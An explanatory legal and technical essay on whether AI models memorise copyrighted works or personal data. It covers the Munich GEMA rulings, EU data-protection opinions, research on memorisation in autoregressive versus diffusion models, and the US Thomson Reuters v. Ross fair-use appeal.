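GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it showed the court ChatGPT's answers to simple requests for the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The answers contained recognisable lyrics. The court compared them with the originals and found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics.

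If a model trained on German text but not on a particular song predicts each next word of the song correctly one time in twenty, its chance of getting 100 words right in a row is 1 in 20¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰. A one-line request doesn't contain the missing words, so if the chatbot had no search engine, they must have come from the weights.

Under the same assumption, lyrics need very little room. Choosing the right word from twenty equally likely ones takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so nine lyrics of 200 words each would need roughly 7,800 bits, or about one kilobyte. This is a theoretical minimum, and a real network presumably uses more. Still, comparing file sizes could not reveal something that small, so a size argument like the one in London would not have helped OpenAI.

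The chamber found that the model had memorised the lyrics and held that this memorisation was reproduction. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the chamber considered it enough that people can perceive the work with technical help. In its view, it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over the model's parameters. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the chamber required the lyrics to be identifiable in the model with sufficient precision and objectivity.

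The chamber treated the answers as further reproductions. OpenAI said that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the chamber disagreed because OpenAI controlled the architecture, the choice of data and the training, and therefore also the risk of memorisation. Simply asking for lyrics did not make the user responsible. The chamber mentioned architecture here only as one of the things the developer chose.

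OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for patterns, unless the rightholder has opted out. The chamber accepted that the exception covers copies made for analysis during training, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a work is not analysing it. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the exception still protects training that doesn't lead to memorisation, so commentators are wrong to read the judgment as a ban on AI training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to measure memorisation. OpenAI has appealed.

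*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, criticises the reasoning. Its author argues that something should count as a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, and worries that courts are treating the technical form of the data as decisive. Under that test, weights would not contain a copy of a work that only a researcher with special tools could recover. But the test seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI with the nine songs, because asking a chatbot for a song's lyrics is a normal way to use it.

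### The same chamber on a music generator

On 31 July 2026, the Munich chamber decided GEMA's case against Suno, whose service turns a written prompt into a finished song. The chamber extended the memorisation theory to a system with both transformer and diffusion components, and compared the way such a model retains music to the way lossy file formats do.

MP3 is a familiar example of a lossy format. An encoder discards sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice and describes the rest with numbers. At a common setting, the file is about an eleventh the size of the same music on a CD, and the player computes an approximation of the original from it. People still regard an MP3 as a copy, even though it contains no sound waves and differs from the CD. The comparison therefore answers two common defences, that weights are only numbers and that the output is never exactly the same as the original.

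The MP3 analogy works less well as a description of how a model is organised. Each MP3 file holds one song, and deleting the file removes only that song. In a neural network, the same weights help produce thousands of songs, so there is usually no separate portion to delete. An MP3 encoder is also designed to preserve every song it receives, while training preserves some works closely and leaves only faint statistical traces of most others. The analogy holds for a work that the model can reproduce. It does not show that a model contains everything in its training data, and the London ratio of 64,000 to 1 is good evidence that it doesn't.

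Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is a lossy compressor, but that alone doesn't mean the download contains photographs. Users receive the compressor without the compressed training images, just as MP3 software comes without music. Any training photograph that survives in the download would have to be in the values of the weights.

*Suno* weakens the idea that diffusion protects a developer, but the case may not test diffusion on its own. In one common design for such systems, a transformer first writes a coarse sequence of audio tokens, and a diffusion component then turns the sequence into detailed sound. In a system like this, the transformer could supply the whole melody while the diffusion component memorises nothing. The chamber could hold the company responsible for the whole product without finding out which part held a song. A court dealing with a diffusion-only system would still need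 evidence about that system.

The number of attempts made for each song also affects what the outputs prove. With lyrics, one match of 100 words is convincing even after a thousand failures, because coincidence is so improbable. With short melodies, a tester who makes hundreds of attempts may well hit a familiar phrase by luck, because eight notes from a seven-note scale can be arranged in only 5.8 million ways (7⁸) and songwriters tend to use the same small fraction of them. The court then needs a longer match, or several features that match together. If a tester types in a song's lyrics, the appearance of those lyrics in the output proves nothing about the weights, although a matching melody might still be evidence.

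The number of attempts needed to produce the song also affects a separate question, whether ordinary users are likely to receive it. A model that produces the song once in 500 attempts may contain it just as surely as one that produces it every time, but the second exposes far more people to it.

### Why London and Munich disagreed

Architecture explains very little of the disagreement. Mrs Justice Smith described weights as the product of learned patterns, which is true of any neural network, including the models behind ChatGPT. If that were enough to show that a model doesn't contain the works it was trained on, OpenAI should have won in Munich. The Munich chamber reasoned that a model contains a work if people can get it back out, which would also apply to a diffusion model that returned a photograph on request. The London experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images derived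 from a training picture. So neither court's reasoning depended on how the model generates its output. Architecture could still matter indirectly, by making memorisation more or less frequent, and researchers have run extraction experiments to measure that.

The difference in evidence explains much more. GEMA gave the Munich court nine songs and the model's matching outputs, while the London court had no memorised Getty photograph before it. Given GEMA's evidence under the same law, the London judge would have had to explain where the lyrics came from before writing that the model stored none of the works. The Munich court inferred memorisation by comparing outputs with originals, so it could not have inferred it from Getty's evidence.

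The evidence in each case depended on what the claimant argued. GEMA claimed that the models contained its members' lyrics and set out to prove it. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy even if they stored no copies of the works, so it accepted that they stored none. The London court's finding that the weights store no copies is therefore close to an agreed fact, and it is not especially strong evidence even about Stable Diffusion.

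Getty argued its case in this way because Stability AI had apparently trained the model abroad, and British copyright law does not cover copying in another country. Section 27(3) offered a way around that obstacle, but it required an imported article that was an infringing copy. GEMA could rely directly on the right of reproduction. Yet the British definition of copying is also broad and includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. If a claimant proved that a model on a British server could output a song's lyrics, a judge would have to decide whether the weights "store" the song, and nothing in the wording of the Act clearly prevents the judge from reaching the same conclusion as the Munich court.

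The London and Munich courts may still disagree about what a copy is. Mondaq's comparison suggests that the London court looked at the data in the model, while the Munich court also considered the model's output. These approaches could lead to different results for a memorised work. No English court has had to choose between them yet, because the Getty case did not involve a memorised work.

### When the answer comes from a website

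A chatbot can also reproduce a text that its weights do not contain, as in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian websites and says that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its articles. Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the answer described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, although the article had mentioned no pool.

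Gemini's models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes an answer. An answer that closely follows an article may therefore come from the fetched text rather than the weights. To prove memorisation, a tester has to switch the search function off.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the Court reject the Hungarian court's two questions about training as hypothetical. In the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wrote that nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. He also wrote that training was not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He added, for completeness,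 that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. This is consistent with the decision of the Munich chamber, which also accepted the exception for analysis and refused it only for memorised works.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses "the trained model in itself" under a heading which states that using works for training involves reproducing them. But this passage is in the hypothetical part of his opinion, and he warns that his views on such matters will sometimes be only provisional. A judge may find his analysis persuasive, but the opinion binds neither the Court of Justice nor any national court. If the Court follows his advice and declines to answer the training questions, its judgment will not resolve the disagreement about weights.

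Szpunar proposed a two-part test for the chatbot's answers. The first part is whether the software reached the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. The second is whether the answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He considered the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test for infringement.

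None of this depends on memorisation or on how the model generates text. A diffusion language model with the same search tool could receive the same article and produce the same paraphrase. If the Court adopts the test, the test would therefore carry over to other architectures, but a finding that one model has memorised an article would not.

### Personal data in the weights

The same question matters under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, even storing them counts as processing personal data. The company that holds them then needs a legal basis for doing so, and people can ask it to disclose, correct or erase what the weights contain about them. Erasure is difficult when the same weights also serve many other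 purposes.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper which concluded that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that models process text as tokens, which are often only fragments of words. To take an invented example, the surname "Schneider" might become "Schn" and "eider", neither of which identifies anyone. Training adjusts weights that express how tokens relate to each other, and the authority argued that no record of a particular person remains. It distinguished tokens from identifiers such as IP addresses, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they can point to an individual.

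The authority concluded from this that a company can hold a language model without processing personal data, and that people cannot demand that the company correct or erase the model's weights. They can still exercise their rights over what users type in and what the chatbot answers. The developer must have a legal basis for training, but in the authority's view, unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

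The description of tokens is accurate, but it doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Letters of the alphabet don't identify anyone either, yet a book made of them can contain someone's address. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether it keeps the information about the order of the tokens. The authority replied that a model stores only general relationships between tokens and that a match between an output and the training data may be coincidental. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for a common name followed by an ordinary phrase, but it fails for a long and unusual sequence, for the same reason it failed in the Munich case. A street address and a telephone number next to the right name are also very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

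LLaDA, the diffusion language model that fills in blanks, uses tokens as autoregressive models do, so the Hamburg argument would apply to it with the same strengths and the same gap. The argument would need reworking for an image generator, because a face is not made up of harmless word fragments.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or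 not. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board listed the evidence a developer can offer that a model is anonymous, including how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether the training method limits what the model learns about any one person, and how well the model withstood attempts to extract training data. It also said that a model trained on recordings of a particular person in order to imitate their voice is clearly not anonymous.

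This is a behavioural test, and it resembles the Munich chamber's approach more than the Hamburg authority's. But the Board asked how likely extraction is, while the Munich chamber already had outputs containing the lyrics. A model could also fail one test and pass the other, for instance by revealing a person's date of birth, which copyright does not protect, or by reciting a poem that mentions no living person.

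The Board's opinion carries more legal weight than the Hamburg paper. It is not binding, but under the GDPR the Board can issue a binding decision when a national authority does not follow one of its opinions. The same test can be applied to different models, but the result for one does not carry over to another, because extraction depends on the particular weights, the filters around them and the effort an attacker is likely to make. The Board also said that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, although it does apply to any new personal data that users enter.

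The Court of Justice later held in *EDPS v. SRB* (September 2025) that data with codes in place of names is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, since that depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people. In that case, an EU agency had given the consulting firm Deloitte coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. A company that downloads a model could similarly argue that, unlike the developer, it has no training data against which to check the weights. That argument might work for statistical traces that can't be interpreted without the original records. It would not help if the model answers an ordinary question with a person's name and address, because the company can read those without the training data.

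## How much do different architectures memorise?

Researchers can test factual claims like those the Munich and London courts made about whether models store works. In this research, a model has memorised a training item if someone could reconstruct the item by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower: it means getting the model to output the item. A successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, because another test might still extract the item.

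### Measuring memorisation in text

The usual test for an autoregressive model takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of success, which is the product of the token probabilities:

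P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 60%. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.5%, or one success in roughly 200 attempts. A single run of the network over the passage yields all 50 probabilities, so the attempts themselves are unnecessary.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. To test whether a passage could reach that threshold by chance, they ran Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold. This supports the Munich court's reasoning that a long match is not a coincidence.

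For a diffusion language model, the probability also depends on the order in which the software fills the blanks and how many it fills in each pass. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiply the token probabilities along one filling order and average the result over many orders. They also prove that more passes make an exact copy more likely, provided that extra correct context never makes the right word less likely.

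The earlier example of "she sells" and "they sell" shows why. Suppose a model has memorised both phrases equally well. If it fills both blanks in one pass, each word of "she sells" has a probability of one half, so the phrase has a probability of one quarter. If it fills one blank at a time, "she" still has a probability of one half, but "sells" then follows with certainty, so the phrase has a probability of one half. The weights are the same in both cases, so a developer who chooses fewer passes for speed also lowers the measured memorisation without removing anything from the model.

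### Measuring memorisation in pictures

To measure memorisation in image diffusion models, researchers generate many pictures and look for near-copies of training images. Exact matching doesn't work for pictures because saving a photograph again can change its pixels. These models also don't directly output the probability of a given picture.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the model in the Getty case. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Using a distance measure, they found near-copies of 94 training images, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. The same procedure on Google's Imagen, using only the 1,000 most duplicated images, found 23.

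The choice of distance measure affects which pictures are flagged as copies. In a further experiment on small pictures, a simple pixel comparison flagged mostly blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble each other whether or not a model has copied them. Nasr and colleagues therefore had to check whether a generated picture was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's nearest neighbours.

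The image model's extraction rate of 0.03% (94 of 350,000 images) can't be meaningfully compared with the roughly 0.6% of book passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 3.1 70B. The passages were chosen at random, and the language model received half of each one. The image model received only captions, and the images were the ones most likely to be memorised. The thresholds also differ. Nasr and colleagues flagged an image only if at least ten of the 500 attempts were nearly identical, so they would usually have missed one that came out once in 100 attempts. A book passage with the same success rate would have counted, because the threshold for passages was 0.1%.

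*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that these image tests rely on outside information, such as known captions or a searchable training set. Someone without it would find fewer copies in the same model.

### Comparing architectures on the same data

Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training an autoregressive and a diffusion language model, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same text with the same computing budget. They then trained both for one pass on emails from the energy company Enron. They tested 3,000 passages that each led up to an email address, and counted the address as extractable if 10,000 attempts would have at least an even chance of producing it. That is a success rate of about one in 14,000 per attempt, a much looser standard than the one for books.

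Extraction yielded 213 addresses from the autoregressive model and 16 from the diffusion model. The diffusion model yielded none when it filled all the blanks in one pass. Luo and colleagues suggest that random blanking disrupts the learning of long passages, and that left-to-right training closely matches the extraction test.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, point out that a diffusion language model can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it. They trained the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream and the autoregressive model Llama 2 on Enron emails for five passes. Given only the preceding text, Llama 2 reproduced 35.9% of the addresses and LLaDA 16.3%. Given all the surrounding text with only the address blanked out, LLaDA reproduced 40.5%. It reproduced only 1.4% before training on these emails, so good guessing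 can't explain the 40.5%.

Llama 2 can also use later text indirectly, by proposing several addresses and keeping the one that fits best. This raised its score to about 50%. It still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin than in the test with preceding text only. Wang and Asokan say a strictly fair comparison is hard because the models also differ in their original training. A similar task could arise in litigation. If a court orders a company to disclose training documents with personal details blacked out, a diffusion model trained on the originals is well suited to filling in the gaps.

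Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, avoided the problem of choosing a prompt by training small models on artificial patterns of 36 black or white squares. They could check every output against the complete training set. Both architectures first learned the rule behind the patterns and later began to copy training examples. For a training set of N patterns, copying began after roughly this many training steps:

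- autoregressive: 2.1 × N^0.97
- diffusion: 35 × N^1.14

With 4,096 patterns, this gives about 6,700 steps for the autoregressive model and 460,000 for the diffusion model, almost 70 times as many. Wang and colleagues suspect that the noise in effect supplies altered examples, so the model rarely receives exactly the same input twice.

| Test | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues: extractable email addresses out of 3,000 | 213 | 16 |
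| Wang and Asokan: addresses reproduced from preceding text only | 35.9% | 16.3% (LLaDA), 2.9% (Dream) |
| Wang and Asokan: addresses reproduced in the strongest test tried on each model | about 50% | 40.5% (LLaDA), 10.8% (Dream) |
| Wang and colleagues: training steps before copying begins, 4,096 patterns | about 6,700 | about 460,000 |

All these results favour diffusion, but none suggests that it prevents memorisation. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a diffusion language model trained on Wikipedia began, after a certain point, to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training text. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) applies the same kind of model to small pictures. When the training set was small enough, the model could restore a training picture after 95% of its values were blanked out.

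For full-size image generators the evidence is weaker. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) extracted 698, 36 and 5 training images from three large autoregressive generators trained on ImageNet. The generator that yielded only 5 uses a small diffusion module to produce its tokens, which fits the pattern in text. But the generator that yielded 698 has 2.1 billion weights, more than twice as many as the diffusion models in earlier extraction work. The autoregressive models were also prompted with part of each picture, while the earlier tests of diffusion models used only a caption. The experiment shows that some autoregressive image generators memorise a good deal, but not how much of this is due to autoregression.

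Diffusion models memorised more in an older comparison. Nasr and colleagues generated a million small pictures from each of several models, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier design that trains one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones. The two diffusion models reproduced 301 and 232 training images. The best GAN reproduced 150, although its pictures were as good as those from the diffusion model that reproduced 301. In 2023, an expert could truthfully have told a court that diffusion models memorise more than the main alternative, but GANs are no longer that alternative.

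### Music and video

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that developers of music generators seldom publish memorisation tests, and that audio diffusion models memorise more when trained on smaller datasets. It also reports that comparing the frequencies in two recordings over time detects copies more reliably than comparing the compact numerical summaries that search tools use.

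In *YuE* (2025), the developers of the autoregressive music generator YuE compared 1,200 training examples with 1,200 outputs made from the original lyrics and a 30-second clip, and concluded that the model creates original music. Yet *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites an independent finding that YuE can replicate songs when given their lyrics.

The conflict may come from the design of the developers' test, which examined the most similar 1% of all pairs. If the test paired every training example with every output, there were 1.44 million pairs, and the top 1% contained 14,400. Even if every output had copied its own source, the copies would have made up only a twelfth of those. A few dozen copied songs, each of which could support a lawsuit, would hardly have changed the overall result.

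Music also requires a decision about what counts as a copy, since a recording and its underlying composition can have different owners. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) separates the two in an audit of a music generator that keeps a log of the tracks it draws on. The audit found one case where the generator reproduced a training track missing from that log, and the copy was of a recording. A tester who listens only for identical sound would miss a new performance of an existing melody, which is the kind of copying a composers' society such as GEMA cares about. For video, *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly separates copied content, which it detects by comparing individual frames, from copied motion, which it detects by comparing the changes between frames.

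### How much depends on architecture?

The largest differences on record are between models of the same architecture. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 autoregressive language models on 200 books. For each book, they calculated how much of the text lies in passages that a model reproduces with a probability of at least 1%. These are the results for two books and three models, all trained on a collection that contains both books:

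| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

For the first book, the highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. Luo and colleagues found a 13-fold difference between architectures. The measures differ, so these two differences can't be compared precisely. Still, someone who wants to know whether a model has memorised a book would learn more from the book's title and the model's name than from knowing that the model is autoregressive.

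Repetition explains part of the variation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Hubble* by inserting passages into training data between zero and 256 times, choosing at random how often to repeat each one. They found that memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once is easier to recover from a model trained on a small collection than from one trained on a large collection. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a set of 50,000 small pictures and retrained a diffusion model, the number of extracted images fell from 1,280 to 986.

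Wei and colleagues found that a model can forget a passage it saw only early in training. A test of the finished weights therefore can't establish one of the London findings, that the weights never contained a copy.

Larger models generally memorise more. In *Beyond Frequency* (2025), memorisation roughly tripled from the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, to the largest, with 12 billion. Size can outweigh architecture. In the test by Luo and colleagues, LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, had 179 extractable addresses, close to the 213 of the much smaller autoregressive model. LLaDA's original training also used about 150 times as much text, so size may not be the only reason. A larger model can also memorise less of a particular book. At a stricter threshold of 50%, Pythia 12B reproduces more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B does, although both figures are tiny.

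Diffusion models may lose some of their advantage when they are trained for more passes over the data, because repetition also drives memorisation. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the autoregressive model begins to overfit earlier, meaning that it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that when unique text is scarce, diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones by training for more passes. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, the best diffusion model used about 29 times the computation of the best autoregressive model. A developer who chooses diffusion for this reason will show the model each document many more times, so the model may not end up memorising less, even if it memorises more slowly per pass.

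The advantage may not come from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the tolerance for repeated data to the random hiding of tokens during training. Autoregressive models did as well or better when trained with comparable randomness. The experiment measured how efficiently models learn from limited data, not how much they copy. If the same explanation holds for copying, a developer could get much of the benefit without changing the architecture.

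### What a court can infer about another model

Evidence about which works a model has memorised seems to carry over to other models better than evidence about how much it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues compared a diffusion model that had memorised 1,280 small pictures with a GAN that had memorised 361. Both had memorised 244 of the same pictures, when chance would predict about ten. Cooper and colleagues found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same famous passages, which many websites repeat. If a claimant proves that one chatbot has memorised a hit song, that is some evidence that another model trained on similar web data has memorised it too, even if that model uses diffusion. The evidence is much weaker if the song is obscure or the second model's developer removed duplicates from the training data.

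The opposite inference is riskier, because failure to extract a work from one model is weak evidence about a different model, and may be weak evidence about the same model if the test was unsuitable. A diffusion language model that doesn't reproduce a work when given only the preceding text could do so when also given the text that follows. A low average doesn't rule out memorisation of a particular work either. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, although its average is only 0.6%. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because memorisation varies from book to book, even for the same author.

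An earlier finding is stronger evidence about a later version of the same model. After LLaDA had memorised the Enron emails, Wang and Asokan trained it further as a chat assistant. It then reproduced fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers. This makes it plausible that a diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one keeps some of what the original memorised, although the experiment didn't involve a conversion. A finding about downloadable weights is less informative about a commercial chatbot with filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained between 4% and 96% of the same book from four such products, under settings that differed between them.

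A company with a diffusion language model could fairly cite Luo and colleagues to argue that a finding against an autoregressive model overstates the risk in its own. Their result can lower a court's estimate of how likely memorisation is, but it can't show that a particular work is absent from the company's model. The company would have to test its model on the work in dispute, with context on both sides of the gap and enough passes to extract any memorised text. It should run the same test on text that wasn't in the model's training data, so that the court can tell memorisation from a good guess.

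## Do fair use rulings on one kind of AI reach another?

Even if a claimant in the United States proves that a developer copied a work, or that a model has memorised it, the developer can still plead fair use. The defence permits some unlicensed copying. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors, which the law firm Klehr Harrison sets out in roughly these terms:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
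2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the work's value or potential market

None of these factors mentions a technology. Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The Supreme Court narrowed that idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith could have licensed her photograph to magazines for the same purpose, so the Court decided this factor against the foundation despite Warhol's new style.

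Fair use mixes law and fact. An appeals court's explanation of "transformative" can bind lower courts in cases about any technology, but the result for a particular company depends on evidence about its copying, its product and its market.

### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

According to Jenner & Block, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first case in which an American court ruled on fair use for AI training data. Ross's founders wanted to let lawyers search case law by asking ordinary questions instead of typing keywords. Their search engine chose passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright.

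The software needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions, and Thomson Reuters had many in its Westlaw database. Westlaw places a set of headnotes above each opinion. Each headnote summarises one point of law, normally in 800 characters or fewer, and links to the matching passage.

Thomson Reuters refused to license this material to Ross, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes. To take an invented example, the headnote "A landlord who accepts late rent waives the right to evict for lateness" becomes a question if the writer adds "Does" at the front and changes "waives" to "waive".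 The passage labeled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software therefore learned from Westlaw's editors how to frame a point of law and where to find it.

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled memo questions but differed a good deal from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them.

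In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) ruled against Ross on fair use, reversing his decision two years earlier to leave the question to a jury. He decided the second and third factors for Ross and the first and fourth for Thomson Reuters, and he considered the fourth the most important. He also wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today", which lawyers have argued about ever since.

Ross is now bankrupt, and the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) calls its technology "decidedly niche" in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. The case is of interest mainly for what it might mean for other developers.

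### The appeals court's decision

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the win a landmark, but Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

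The court first held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright. The law requires only a little creativity, and editors choose which point each headnote covers, which facts to include and how to word it.

Ross's best fact on fair use was that its customers never saw a headnote. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists the questions on appeal, one of which described a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". The judges were not persuaded. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes their reasoning that training was an "intermediate step", which arguably made "a slight degree of difference in use", but that Ross took that step for the benefit of its research platform. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

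The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually direct. Ross compared its product and prices with Westlaw's in its advertisements, its executives hoped customers would treat the product as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Few developers of general chatbots will have left such direct evidence of competing with any one publisher.

In her account of the facts, Montgomery-Reeves writes that Ross's AI was not generative, "meaning it would not create any new expression". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a special effort to note this, and that copyright lawyers expect AI litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

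Her sentence defines "generative" by a product's output rather than the network inside it, so Ross's product would have counted as generative if Ross had just added a component that composed answers. Autoregressive and diffusion models both create new expression when they generate text or pictures, so both are generative under this definition. The distinction therefore gives developers of generative AI no reason to prefer one of these architectures over the other.

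The sentence also describes Ross's product, and it leaves open whether a generative product would have won. A later court has to work that out from the reasons for the decision.

### Does it matter that Ross's tool was not generative?

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, has an interest in a broad ruling. Its view is in the title of an article by Kevin Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. There is a good argument for that view. Ross lost even though it showed its users nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters, so a chatbot that sometimes reproduces its training text would seem to be in a weaker position. The court also considered the finished product, not only the training step, and every generative model has both.

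Lawyers who expect a narrower effect point to the trial judge's sentence about non-generative AI. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, thought that sentence left developers of generative models "ample room" to distinguish their cases on the facts. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) suggested that the sentence might limit the ruling's persuasive effect in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both wrote about the 2025 decision before the appeal.

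The briefs for Ross took different positions on generative AI. One asked the appeals court to recognise that the case differed from generative AI cases and to avoid unintended consequences for them. Another argued that the trial judge had relied on a colloquial idea of "generative" that did not fit how the technology works. A company that trains generative models could benefit from either argument, because it would want a ruling confined to search tools if Ross lost and one that covered AI in general if Ross won.

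Ross also had support from outside the AI industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group, joined two library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org in a brief supporting Ross. Several of these groups depend on fair use for their own work. The Internet Archive, for instance, digitises books, and Public.Resource.Org puts legal texts and standards online. A narrow reading of fair use could hurt them even if they never train a model.

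The Authors Alliance represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, many of them academics who quote and reuse other people's writing. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it argues that the court did a disservice to fair use and got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would give someone control of the idea. The merger objection has some force for a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, but it would rarely help a developer that copied novels, songs or photographs.

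Changing one fact at a time helps weigh these positions. If Ross had trained a language model on the same headnotes and sold lawyers answers in fresh wording, its product would have been generative but would still have competed with Westlaw for the same law firms. Ross's defence would probably have been no stronger. If a linguist had instead trained Ross's original search software on the headnotes solely to study how legal English changes, the software would still have been non-generative, but Westlaw would have lost no customers, so the main reason for the ruling would not apply.

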